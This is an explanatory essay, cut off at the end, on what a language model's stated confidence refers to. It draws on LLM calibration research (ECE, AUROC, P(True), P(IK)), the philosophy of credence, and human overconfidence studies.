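# What a language model's stated confidence refers to

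## The question, with one worked example

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict what text comes next, and it answers questions by generating text in this way. If the user asks, it will also write down how sure it is. In an example from *SteerConf* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a user asks which is bigger, 9.8 or 9.10, and requests a confidence along with the answer. The model replies "9.8, 80%". That percentage is the model's stated confidence, which research papers mostly call "verbalized confidence". People use it to decide whether to rely on an answer or check it first. Kumaran (2026) points out in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that for many widely used models it is the only measure of confidence available, because outsiders cannot see the model's internal probabilities.

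The referent of a stated confidence is the thing the number is about, and it is hard to identify. For the 80% here, the obvious candidate is the chance that 9.8 is the right answer, and researchers often spell this out in the prompt. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, added a note to every prompt that the confidence "indicates how likely you think your answer is true". Even with that instruction, the number might instead reflect how often the model would give the same answer if asked again, how unclear the question was, or the manner of the character the model is playing.

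### Where the answer and the number come from

A model handles text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given all the text before it. These token probabilities are commonly used in one of two ways to pick the next token. Taking the most probable token at every step gives the greedy answer, which in principle is the same each time. Sampling instead draws each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different tries. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. At 1 they stay as the model computed them, and close to 0 the samples nearly always match the greedy answer. Users cannot always set the temperature. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists it among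 the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports.

A token probability measures how likely a piece of text is, which is different from how confident the model is that the text is true. In Xiong and colleagues' example, "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", each word follows naturally from the ones before, but the sentence is false. Token probabilities also depend on wording. A model that is certain about the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", so its probability is spread over several strings with the same meaning. The usual remedy is to sample many answers at temperature 1, group them by meaning and count the answers in each group. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses this method. A group's share of the samples is called its sample frequency.

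A language model generates its stated confidence the same way it generates its answer. *ConfTuner* (2025) notes that "Confidence: 80%" is a sequence of tokens, not a numeric output. The model writes "80" because "80" was a likely continuation of text that already contained the question, the answer and a request for a percentage. The number could match a probability the model computed while producing its answer, but this process doesn't guarantee it.

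The numbers can be far apart. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared them on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam with ten options per question. The models tested were fairly weak and got 16 to 29% of the questions right. Their average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above their average token-probability confidence, and 60 to 78 points above their accuracy.

### Calibration, ECE and AUROC

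Researchers mostly judge stated confidence by comparing it with correctness over many questions. A model is calibrated if, among all the answers to which it attaches confidence $p$, a share $p$ turn out correct:

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{stated confidence} = p) = p$$

Calibration is a property of a set of cases. A single answer given with 80% confidence is either right or wrong, and neither result shows that 80% was a bad estimate.

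Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model is from perfect calibration. To compute it, we sort answers into groups with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Suppose a model answers 200 questions. It states 80% confidence on 100 of them and gets 60 right, then states 95% confidence on the other 100 and gets 90 right. The gaps are 0.20 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.125.

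AUROC, by contrast, measures whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win. For the 200 questions above, the bet wins 48% of the time and ties 44% of the time, which gives an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

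The two measures can disagree completely. If the model in this example, which is right 75% of the time overall, wrote 75% after every answer, its ECE would drop to zero and its AUROC to 0.5. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives this general problem as a reason to report both. Xiong and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-4, which wrote 100% every time when it worked step by step through a set of school mathematics problems. It got 93.6% of them right, so its ECE was only 0.064, but its stated confidence was no help in finding the mistakes.

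### Who won the first World Cup?

Suppose someone types "Who won the first World Cup?" and nothing else. Several sports have a World Cup. The figures in the last two columns below are invented.

| What the asker may mean | Right answer | Chance that the asker means it | Times in 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's football | Uruguay | 0.80 | 70 |
| Women's football | United States | 0.05 | 12 |
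| Men's cricket | West Indies | 0.10 | 10 |
| Men's rugby union | New Zealand | 0.05 | 8 |

We assume that the model has learned enough sporting history to answer correctly for any sport the asker named. We also assume that its greedy answer is Uruguay and that the 100 samples match its probabilities exactly. The model answers "Uruguay" and has to add a percentage. What percentage should it give?

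If the number is the probability that Uruguay is the answer this person wants, it should be 80%, the chance that they mean men's football. If it is how often the model answers Uruguay, it should be 70%.

A third number is the chance that an answer drawn at random from the model is the one the asker wants. The typed words are the same whatever the asker has in mind, so the draw doesn't depend on the meaning. For each sport one can multiply the chance of drawing its answer by the chance that the asker means it, and then add up:

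$$0.70 \times 0.80 + 0.12 \times 0.05 + 0.10 \times 0.10 + 0.08 \times 0.05 = 0.58$$

If the asker adds "in men's football", all the numbers move close to 100%. Even without that addition, the model could defend a number near 100% if it takes the number to refer to the claim that Uruguay won the first men's football World Cup, because its only doubt is about what the question means. Doubt about the question and doubt about the fact need different responses. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) notes that an ambiguous request calls for asking the user what they meant, while a missing fact calls for looking it up. A bare "80%" doesn't show which of these is needed.

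The gap between 58% and 80% is partly due to when the model gives its number. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confidence stated before the model starts thinking, which should be the chance that it will solve the question, from confidence stated after the answer, which should be the chance that the answer is right. In the World Cup example, the model should write 58% just before it samples an answer, 80% after "Uruguay" and 10% after "West Indies".

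The 70% and the 80% are separate quantities, and nothing forces them to agree, even roughly. In the table, the model brings up women's football more than twice as often as askers mean it, and it could do so while still being able to state that only one asker in twenty does. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler case of the same mismatch. A model told that a coin lands heads with probability 0.7 will repeat the 0.7 correctly when asked, but the token probabilities from which it samples its own coin flips don't match it.

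A calibration test can only partly determine which number is right. Suppose many people type this question and get sampled answers. A model that writes 58% every time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that writes 80% after "Uruguay", 10% after "West Indies" and 5% after each of the other two answers. The second model is more useful and has a much better AUROC (about 0.82 against 0.5), but calibration alone doesn't favour it.

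The result also depends on the answer key, the reference answers used for marking. Suppose the key accepts only "Uruguay", whatever the asker meant. Then the right confidence after "Uruguay" is 100%, and the chance that a random sample is marked correct is 70%, the same as the sample frequency. These last two quantities were previously 12 points apart. Now that they are equal, no result on this question could show which one a stated 70% referred to.

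Test designers tend to remove ambiguity from their questions beforehand. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, each required to have a single, indisputable answer. One question about a World Cup names the tournament (the men's FIFA World Cup), the year, the two teams and the kind of goal. Some ambiguity still got through. The benchmark's estimated error rate is around 3%, and the causes include a question about the distance between two cities that didn't specify driving or flying. Tests like this can measure whether confidence matches correctness, but they show little about how doubt over a question's meaning would affect a model's stated confidence.

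The stated number may also change with the persona the model is asked to adopt. The same model may say "Uruguay, 100%" as a boastful pundit and "Uruguay, 50%" as a nervous librarian. The 50% matches none of the numbers worked out above. The 100% fits the plain historical claim, but a boastful pundit might well say 100% after a wrong answer too. Zhou and colleagues tried something similar with GPT-3.5 on an object-counting task. With an ordinary prompt, the model wrote 100% on answers that were right about half the time. When they told it to be very cautious and give most answers low confidence, the answers that still got 100% were right about 90% of the time, and those at 10% were right about 10% of the time. The model was better calibrated with the cautious prompt, at least on this task, but that doesn't mean it was more sincere.

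### Four questions in one

"What does the 80% refer to?" turns out to contain at least four questions, and an answer to one can leave the others open.

**Which proposition is the number about?** The answer determines what would have to be true for a high number to be right. The number could be about whether Uruguay won the first men's football World Cup, whether "Uruguay" is the answer this asker wants, or whether the model would say "Uruguay" again. Researchers' standards also vary. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier work that compared models' stated probabilities for names of states or countries with how often those names occur in a body of text, which is a different target from the probability that an event holds.

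**Which quantity does stated confidence track?** The answer has to be measured, and it may differ from what the statement claims. A thermometer on a sunny wall is meant to give the air temperature but follows the temperature of the wall. Kumaran's experiments suggest that stated confidence may be similar. He defines confidence as the probability that the chosen answer is correct, and has models rate their answers. Each model later decides whether to stand by its answer or say "I don't know". Across four models and two tests, ratings on a ten-step verbal scale predicted that decision better than they predicted correctness, by a median of 0.13 in AUROC. For confidence computed from token probabilities, the median difference was only 0.018. Stated confidence also seems to track token probabilities only weakly, if at all. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*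 (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models and found an average correlation of 0.135 between the two across individual questions. Telling the models to reflect their final-layer probabilities didn't significantly improve the match.

**What process produces the stated confidence?** The model might assess its answer and report the result, or it might just imitate the percentages people write in similar contexts. Xiong and colleagues suspected some imitation because the numbers they collected were multiples of five, mostly between 80 and 100%. Even a number that tracks accuracy quite well could come from a process that has little to do with assessing the answer, for instance if the model has learned that people sound surer about easy topics.

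**Whose confidence is it?** One model writes both the pundit and the librarian, so it isn't obvious that either number is the model's own confidence. The same doubt applies to the default assistant, which is also a character the model was trained to write. Philosophers disagree about whether there is any subject there to have a credence (a degree of belief).

Different evidence bears on each of these. Repeated sampling can show what a number tracks, and ambiguous questions can help test which proposition it is about. Tracing a model's internal activations is the most direct way to study the process, though someone could know every step that leads to "80" and still not know whether the 80 was about Uruguay's win or about what the asker meant. Whose confidence it is depends partly on what happens when a model speaks as someone else and partly on what it takes to have a belief.

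## A weather forecaster's 70 per cent: credence and calibration in people

In several ways, a weather forecaster's stated probability is easier to interpret than a language model's. Suppose a forecaster says on Monday evening that there is a 70% chance of rain on Tuesday, where "rain" means that the gauge at the local airport collects a measurable amount. It is then clear which proposition the number is about. She has studied the charts, she isn't playing a character, and nobody doubts that she has beliefs. Even so, philosophers have argued for about a century over what a number like hers expresses.

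### What the number could express

One answer starts from what the forecaster would do. In *Truth and Probability* (1926), the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey complained, in a passage quoted in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief*, that being told to believe something to degree 2/3 isn't very enlightening unless one knows what sort of belief that is. He suggested that the degree of a belief is roughly the extent to which we are prepared to act on it, and that bets can measure it. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if it rains on Tuesday and nothing otherwise. If the forecaster would buy it at any price below 70p and sell it at any price above, her degree of belief in rain is 0.7. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti went further and defined probability by such prices. The prices must be consistent with each other. If she would also pay 40p for a ticket that pays £1 if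 it doesn't rain, she could spend £1.10 on a pair of tickets that is certain to pay exactly £1. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book.

But whether the forecaster would take a bet depends on more than her belief. She might disapprove of gambling, need the 70p for her bus fare, or start to wonder what the person offering the bet knows. Ramsey knew this, and his full method replaces money with outcomes whose value to the person is also measured from her choices. Bradley, in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, describes it as a way to construct two scales, one for strength of belief and one for strength of desire. The method assumes that people choose whatever has the best expected consequences given their partial beliefs, which Ramsey admitted was only an approximation to the truth. Three years later, in *Probability and Partial Belief*, he gave up the psychological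 reading and treated subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility. On that view, the forecaster's 0.7 has more to do with what consistency requires of her choices than with anything she feels about Tuesday.

In 1954, the American statistician Leonard Savage built a theory of probability from people's choices. The forecaster could be offered a choice between two bets with the same prize, one that it will rain and one that she will draw a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. If she prefers to bet on rain when 69 of the balls are red, and on the urn when 71 are, her probability of rain is about 0.70. Savage proved that if all her preferences obey certain axioms, exactly one set of probabilities, together with a scale of values, represents her as maximising expected value. The 70% is then a number in the best summary of her preferences.

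But the uniqueness depends on the assumption that the prize is worth as much to her in wet weather as in dry. If the prize is an umbrella, the same choices also fit a forecaster who thinks rain is only 50% likely and values the umbrella 7/3 times as much on a wet day. Savage's defenders can switch to a prize that she values equally either way. That helps in practice, but these choices can't reveal whether she does value it equally. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, in "What Are Degrees of Belief?" (2007), gave a more radical case, a Zen monk who has no preferences but still has opinions about what is likely. One could reply that the monk's credences consist in the preferences he would have if he began to care about things. It isn't clear why those would match his present opinions, though, since such a large change might also alter what he believes.

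Eriksson and Hájek concluded that we should treat degree of belief as a basic concept and stop trying to define it. A similar but less austere view treats credence as a mental state that we identify by its causes and effects. The charts raise the forecaster's credence in rain. That credence, combined with her wish to stay dry, makes her cancel a picnic. It also leads her to say "70%" and to be mildly surprised if Tuesday is dry. On this view, bets are evidence of credence, as a thermometer reading is evidence of temperature. This seems to be the most natural view of the forecaster, but her cancelled picnic and mild surprise fit a credence of 68% as well as one of 70%, and real people's choices don't fit any single set of probabilities exactly. Defenders of the view can accept this and say that a person's credence may be a vague range, with "70%" as a convenient label for it.

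Alternatively, she could believe outright that rain has a probability of 70%. The number would then be part of what she believes, much as "70 metres" is part of a belief that a tower is 70 metres tall. This probability can't always be objective chance. The chance that it rained last night is already 0 or 1, but if she hadn't looked, she could still be 70% confident that it did. Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, therefore considers evidential probability, the degree to which a body of evidence supports a proposition. This view might explain why nobody should be 75% confident of rain and 75% confident of no rain. If evidential support obeys the rules of probability, the two beliefs contradict each other.

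The main objection that Lennertz answers uses a case adapted from the philosopher Jason Konek. Amy knows that her package has arrived if and only if the prime number $2^{82{,}589{,}933}-1$ ends in 1 or 3. A prime that large must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. Amy hasn't done the arithmetic to find out which, so she is 50% confident that the package has arrived. But she knows that her evidence settles the question, so she believes that the evidential probability is either 0 or 100%. (It is 100%, because the number ends in 1.) So she has a credence of 50% without believing that any probability is 50%.

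Lennertz replies that Amy accepts that the probability is 50%, which means she relies on it for some practical purpose without believing it. Someone might likewise use Newton's laws to work out where a water balloon will land while thinking that Einstein's theory is the true one. This explains how Amy can bet sensibly, but it may not explain why she should accept 50% rather than 20%. The obvious reason is that she finds the two pairs of digits equally likely, and that looks like the credence the account was meant to explain.

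On the last account, "70%" might mean that it rains on 70% of days like Tuesday. This is more plausible for rain than for many other subjects because meteorologists have records. Some frequentists think a probability can only mean a frequency. Richard von Mises, for example, held that a probability of death belongs to a class of people and has no meaning for a single person.

### Days like Tuesday

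On the frequency account, the probability of rain on Tuesday depends on which days count as like Tuesday. Suppose it rains on 45% of November days, on 30% of days that follow a dry day, and on 80% of days with a front approaching from the west. If Tuesday is all of these, the account gives three different probabilities. The set of cases counted is the reference class, and the difficulty of choosing it is the reference class problem. A standard reply, from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. This works well when one class lies inside another, but it doesn't settle whether to use days after a dry day or days with an approaching front if the records contain too few days that are both. The narrowest class of all contains only Tuesday, so its frequency of rain is either 0 or 100%.

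Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argues that the problem affects every theory of probability informative enough to guide reasoning, including rivals of the frequency account. He separates a metaphysical problem from an epistemological one. The metaphysical problem is what *the* probability of rain on Tuesday is, and he dissolves it by taking conditional probability as basic. There is a probability of rain given that it is November and another given an approaching front, and we needn't look for a further one that depends on no condition. Hájek concedes that the epistemological problem remains. The forecaster still has to announce one number, and knowing that each conditional probability is correct doesn't tell her which one to use.

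### What calibration tests

We can check a forecaster's calibration without knowing what they mean by 70%, so calibration seems to avoid these disputes. But very different forecasts can pass the test, as they did in the World Cup example. Suppose it rains on 50 of 100 days. A forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated. So is one who says 90% on 50 days, of which 45 are rainy, and 10% on the other 50, of which 5 are rainy.

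The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none), does separate them. Lower is better. In a group of days where a calibrated forecaster says $p$, it rains on a share $p$ of the days, and each of these adds $(1-p)^2$. The remaining days add $p^2$ each, so the average is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

That gives 0.25 for the forecaster who always says 50% and 0.09 for the one who says 90% or 10%. The second forecaster also has an AUROC of 0.90, against 0.5 for the first. (A forecaster also gets the best expected Brier score by stating the probability she really holds.)

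On 45 of the rainy days, one forecaster said 50% and the other said 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated, so calibration can't show which of them was right for any one of those days. A third forecaster who said 100% before every rainy day and 0% before every dry one would be perfectly calibrated too. Calibration also doesn't show that a forecaster is sincere. The one who always says 50% could have seen all the other's charts and privately agreed with her, and he would still be perfectly calibrated.

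A tester could make the test harder for the first forecaster by dividing the days into classes. Suppose the air pressure was falling on exactly the days when the second forecaster said 90%. On those days, the first forecaster said 50% and it rained 90% of the time. He is calibrated over all days but badly miscalibrated over days with falling pressure, so the result depends on which classes the tester chooses, which is the reference class problem again. Testing over more classes rules out more forecasters. But if each day is its own class, only forecasts of 0 and 100% can pass, so the second forecaster fails too, as does anyone else who was ever unsure.

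Calibration is still connected with credence. If the forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.7 on each of 100 days, she should expect 70 rainy days, because expected values add even when the weather on one day affects the weather on the next. Her credences are each about a single day, but together they commit her to an expectation about how often it will rain.

The statistician Philip Dawid proved a much stronger result in "The Well-Calibrated Bayesian" (1982). He considered a forecaster whose credences obey the probability rules and who learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast. By her own credences, the expected gap between forecast and outcome is zero every day, and over an endless series the gaps average out to zero. She must therefore be certain that, if she says 70% on infinitely many days, it will rain on 70% of them. The same holds for any selection of days that she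 could make from past results alone. The theorem doesn't show that she will be calibrated, only that she must be certain of it. Dawid found this uncomfortable because real forecasters are often miscalibrated, yet an ideally coherent one must give zero probability to being miscalibrated herself.

Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, used calibration in 1983 to argue for the probability rules without mentioning bets. A forecaster who gives 70% to rain and 50% to no rain can't be calibrated in any possible series of days, because the shares of rainy and dry days add up to 100%. Roughly, van Fraassen showed that credences obey the rules just when some possible series of cases would match them. Frequencies can therefore be used to judge credences without treating a credence as a claim about frequencies. But the standard is weak, since even a forecaster who gives snow a 90% chance every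 day in the Sahara meets it, because there could be a series of days in which it snowed that often.

### One answer or fifty

If a person's confidence in single answers commits them to an expected number of correct answers, we can test whether their own estimate of that number matches it. In the first experiment in *Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991), 80 students at the University of Konstanz answered two-choice questions and gave a confidence between 50% and 100% after each. After every 50 questions, they also estimated how many of those 50 they had got right.

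Fifty of the questions were general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. The other 300 asked which of two West German cities had more inhabitants. The experimenters drew 25 cities at random from the 65 with more than 100,000 people and used every possible pair, so these questions weren't chosen for being tricky. A second experiment, with 97 new students, was similar. Its rows below give the figures for the group that made an estimate after every 50 questions.

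| Questions | Average confidence | Actually correct | Students' estimate of share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, general knowledge | 66.7% | 52.9% | about 51% |
| Experiment 1, random city pairs | 70.8% | 71.7% | about 53% |
| Experiment 2, general knowledge | 71.0% | 56.8% | 52.0% |
| Experiment 2, random city pairs | 79.2% | 74.5% | 63.5% |

On general knowledge, the students were overconfident about single answers but estimated their totals quite accurately. On the city pairs, their confidence in single answers was close to their accuracy, but they greatly underestimated their totals. In all four rows, the estimated total is well below the average confidence.

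Gigerenzer and colleagues explain both results by reference classes. Someone who is asked whether Heidelberg or Bonn is larger, and doesn't remember the populations, looks for a cue that goes with size among German cities, such as a football team in the top division. When only one of two West German cities had a team, that city was the larger one 91% of the time, so a person who has learned this from experience and relies on the cue should be about 91% confident. When the same person is asked how many of 50 answers were right, they think about a different class, earlier quizzes. Quiz-setters like questions on which the usual cues fail, which makes confidence in single answers too high on an ordinary quiz. People expect quizzes to be like that, so they underestimate their score when the city pairs are chosen at random.

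On this explanation, a person's confidence is about one answer, but they derive it from a frequency among cities. That frequency is easy to mistake for what the confidence refers to. A person who says 91% because of the football cue need not be claiming anything about football teams, or about how often they answer quiz questions correctly.

The second experiment made it harder to attribute the gap to a misunderstanding, because the experimenters told the students, in writing and aloud, that X% of the answers they rated X% should be correct. At the end, the students estimated how many answers they had got right at each level of confidence, and 67 of the 97 thought some of their "100%" answers were wrong. Most explained in interviews that they had been completely confident in each answer, but knew that a few would turn out wrong and couldn't tell which.

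That is understandable, but it is inconsistent if the percentages are credences. Someone with a credence of exactly 1 in each of 20 answers must expect all 20 to be correct. Gigerenzer and colleagues point out that overconfidence needn't violate probability theory, because on some views a single-case probability and a long-run frequency are different kinds of thing. This is a fair objection to comparing people's confidence with their actual success rate, but it is weaker here because both numbers are the students' own opinions about the same answers. Either the students were incoherent, or "100%" meant something looser to them, such as having no particular reason to doubt the answer.

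The gap shrank when the students made their estimates after every 2 questions instead of every 50, from 18.9 to 6.9 percentage points on general knowledge and from 15.7 to 3.3 on the city pairs. Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest that people can still remember their confidence in the last two answers and use it for the estimate. The change makes it unlikely that people simply use the two response scales differently, since the gap should then have stayed the same.

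In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991), Gigerenzer concluded more broadly that most so-called errors in probabilistic reasoning don't violate probability theory, and that apparently stable errors disappear when researchers respect distinctions such as single case versus frequency. Defenders of the research he was criticising replied that frequency judgments also show large and systematic biases. Random sampling doesn't always remove overconfidence either. In 1992, Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky asked people which of two randomly chosen American states had the higher rate of high-school graduation, and found substantial overconfidence. People may have good cues for a state's population but poor ones for its graduation rate. Gigerenzer and colleagues could accommodate this result, since they expect good calibration only where people know the environment well. But that makes their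 theory harder to test, because researchers must establish separately which environments people know well.

The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of judgment seems stronger than the evidence that people are well calibrated on natural questions. The difference appeared in both experiments and with both kinds of question, and about 85% of the students in the second experiment showed it individually.

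### Confidence and certainty in the brain

Neuroscientists who study decisions want a definition of confidence that also works for animals that can't speak. One proposal reserves "confidence" for the probability that a choice is correct given the evidence, and "certainty" for all the other probabilities that the brain may represent. Imagine driving at night when the car in front brakes suddenly. From what the driver sees and from the sense of balance, the brain forms a spread of probabilities over possible directions of travel, and from these it works out the chance that swerving left is better than swerving right. All of this is certainty, and it exists before any decision. Once the driver settles on left, there is also a confidence, the probability that left was the right choice. In symbols, with $z$ for the option that is really best and $d$ for the decision, confidence in option $k$ is

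$$\Pr(z = k \mid d = k, \text{evidence}).$$

When someone chooses among four options, each option has a probability of being correct, and confidence is the probability that the chosen one is. In the World Cup example, the probabilities that the asker meant each of the four sports describe certainty, while the 80% after "Uruguay" is a confidence. Confidence alone is enough for many purposes. In one task, a rat chooses between options and then waits an unpredictable time for a reward that comes only if it chose correctly. How long it should wait depends on the probability that its choice was right, not on the probabilities of the options it rejected. If new evidence arrives and the rat can reconsider, it needs those probabilities too.

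People also use "confidence" in ways that don't fit this definition. *The Sense of Confidence during Probabilistic Learning* covers confidence in an estimate, here of how likely one event is to follow another, and measures it by the estimate's precision. The weather forecaster could have this kind of confidence too. She might say 70% after studying thousands of similar days, or after a glance at the sky, and be much surer of the 70% in the first case.

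Even for plain choices, defining confidence as the probability of being right may not describe what people report. *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis* tested this definition with three options and found that the difference between the probabilities of the best and second-best options best explained people's reports. If confidence follows that difference, someone who finds the options 50%, 45% and 5% likely should feel much less confident than someone who finds them 50%, 25% and 25% likely, though both have the same chance of being right.

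*Perceptual confidence judgments reflect self-consistency* rejects the definition more directly. Being correct means agreeing with the true state of the world, which observers don't know, so the paper proposes that their confidence reflects whether they would make the same decision again. That reasoning is weak, because a forecaster doesn't know Tuesday's weather either, which is why she gives a probability. The proposal could still be right about what people's reports track. Accuracy and consistency usually rise and fall together, because clear evidence increases both, so telling them apart takes questions that people reliably get wrong. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite one from an older experiment, which asked whether three quarters of the world's cacao comes from Africa or South America. Only 4.8% of people correctly chose Africa. Most of the others would probably say South America again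 if asked tomorrow, so a confidence of 95% could be about right as a forecast of their next answer but far too high as the probability that their answer is correct.

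## Rating one answer and rating one's own knowledge

A stated confidence of 80% could refer to one particular answer or to the model's knowledge of the question, whatever answer it gives. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic devised a separate measurement for each in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They worked with models of up to 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Nearly all their tests used models trained only to predict text, with no further training as chat assistants.

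### P(True) and P(IK)

P(True) measures a model's confidence in a proposed answer. The prompt gives a question, such as "Who was the first president of the United States?", and a proposed answer, such as George Washington. It then asks whether the proposed answer is (A) True or (B) False, and ends with "The proposed answer is:". P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to "(A)" at that point. It is a token probability rather than a percentage the model writes, but it is the probability of a judgment about the answer, not of the answer itself.

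Kadavath and colleagues had each model judge its own sampled answers. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding worked examples improved its calibration. On short-answer tasks, showing the model five of its samples for the same question before asking about one of them also helped. For the largest model, answers with P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general.

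P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the predicted probability that the model will answer a question correctly when it samples at temperature 1. The prediction comes from the question alone, before there is any answer to rate. To train it, the team had the model answer each question 30 times. If 20 of the answers were right, they put 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" into the training data, and 10 copies labelled "I don't know". They then trained the model, with an extra output added for the purpose, to predict the label. If the output gives "I know" a probability of $p$, its total penalty on this question is

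$$-20\log p - 10\log(1-p),$$

which is smallest at $p = 2/3$. So training pushes P(IK) towards the share of the model's own samples that are correct.

The team also considered asking the model "With what confidence could you answer this question?" and having it write a percentage. Early experiments showed no major gain from this, so they kept the extra output.

P(IK) was very well calibrated on new trivia questions. The table gives its AUROC for the largest model. AUROC here measures how well P(IK) separates questions the model usually gets right from the rest.

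| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing short Python programs | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

When a model was trained only on trivia, its P(IK) partly generalized to other tasks but was often poorly calibrated on them. P(IK) did respond to information in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, putting a Wikipedia article about Idaho's hall of fame at the start of the prompt raised P(IK) from 18% to 78%.

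Kadavath and colleagues describe P(True) as a question about the world and P(IK) as a question about the model. The two can differ widely on a single question. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, suggested to them the example of asking a model to name a composite number between 1 and 100, meaning one that can be split into smaller factors. A model that picks numbers at random will be right about three quarters of the time, so its P(IK) should be about 75%. P(True) should be close to 100% if the model picks 51, which is 3 × 17, and close to zero if it picks 53, which is prime. P(IK) should be about 75% in both cases.

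For a model whose numbers are consistent, P(IK) is the average of P(True) over the answers it might give:

$$P(\text{IK}) = \sum_a \Pr(\text{model answers } a)\times \Pr(a \text{ is correct})$$

This is the sum that gave 58% in the World Cup example, where the confidence after "Uruguay" was 80%.

P(IK) could reflect what a particular model knows, or it could reflect which questions are hard for everyone. To check, the researchers took two models of the same size trained on different text and picked out the trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 46.3% on the questions only A got right and 40.8% on those only B got right. Model B's averages were 47.7% on the questions only B got right and 40.9% on those only A got right. Each model's average was higher on the questions it alone got right, but the differences are small, so much of what P(IK) measures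 may be general difficulty.

### A best guess and its probability

Earlier work suggested that training models as assistants, as with ChatGPT, made their token probabilities less well calibrated. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) therefore had the models write their confidence as a number. Their basic prompt tells the model to give only "your best guess and the probability that it is correct". The model writes the guess first, then a probability from 0.0 to 1.0.

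Taken literally, this is a request to rate one answer. "It" refers to the guess, which is already in the text when the model writes the number. The request doesn't cover how much the model knows about the subject, how hard the question is or how often the model would make the same guess again. The wording also leaves open what counts as correct, as the World Cup example showed.

The team tested five chat models on three sets of questions: trivia (TriviaQA), school science (SciQ), and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). They compared the models' stated probabilities with how often each model's most common answer came up in ten samples. GPT-4's stated probabilities had the lower expected calibration error (ECE) on all three sets, with 0.024 against 0.078 on trivia, 0.201 against 0.219 on science, and 0.350 against 0.445 on misconceptions. When the prompt asked for four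 guesses with a probability for each, the ECE on science fell to 0.056. Claude 1's stated probabilities, though, had a higher ECE on science than its sample frequencies, 0.265 against 0.216.

In one variant, the model gave its guess first and was asked for a probability in a second message. The literal request was the same, but ChatGPT's ECE rose from 0.068 to 0.131 on trivia and from 0.234 to 0.340 on science. Some of the guesses may also have changed, so the stated confidence may not account for the whole difference.

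These results could suggest that the models were rating their guesses, as the prompt asked. But a number that ignores the guess can do well on the same tests. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, show this with a simulation. Suppose that each question has an ease $c$, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that every answer to it has a chance $c$ of being right. A score that gives $c$ after every answer, without taking any account of what the answer was, is perfectly calibrated. Its AUROC is also high. Right answers come mostly from easy questions, so their ease has density $2c$, while a share $2c - c^2$ of the wrong answers come from questions with ease below $c$. The chance that a random right answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one is therefore

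$$\int_0^1 2c\,(2c - c^2)\,dc = \tfrac{5}{6} \approx 0.83.$$

This score is a perfect P(IK), yet it is useless for choosing between two answers to the same question.

The wording "best guess" makes the two even harder to separate. If the model always gives its greedy answer, the sum for P(IK) has only one term, so the chance that the model will answer correctly equals the chance that its answer is correct. Testing which of the two the stated number reflects requires giving the model an answer it wouldn't have chosen.

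### The same answer in three contexts

Kim and Kang (2026) did this in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, but their main experiment was about why studies disagree on whether stated confidence or token probabilities are better calibrated. They suspected that part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure token probabilities.

They took Tian and colleagues' prompt and ran it on five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions, which makes 20 combinations. For every question they recorded the greedy answer, the stated confidence and whether the answer was correct, and they kept all three fixed from then on. They varied only the score computed from token probabilities, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Those probabilities depend on the text that comes before the answer, and Kim and Kang read them in three contexts:

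- The user's message contains the question followed by "Answer:", and the model's reply starts with the answer.
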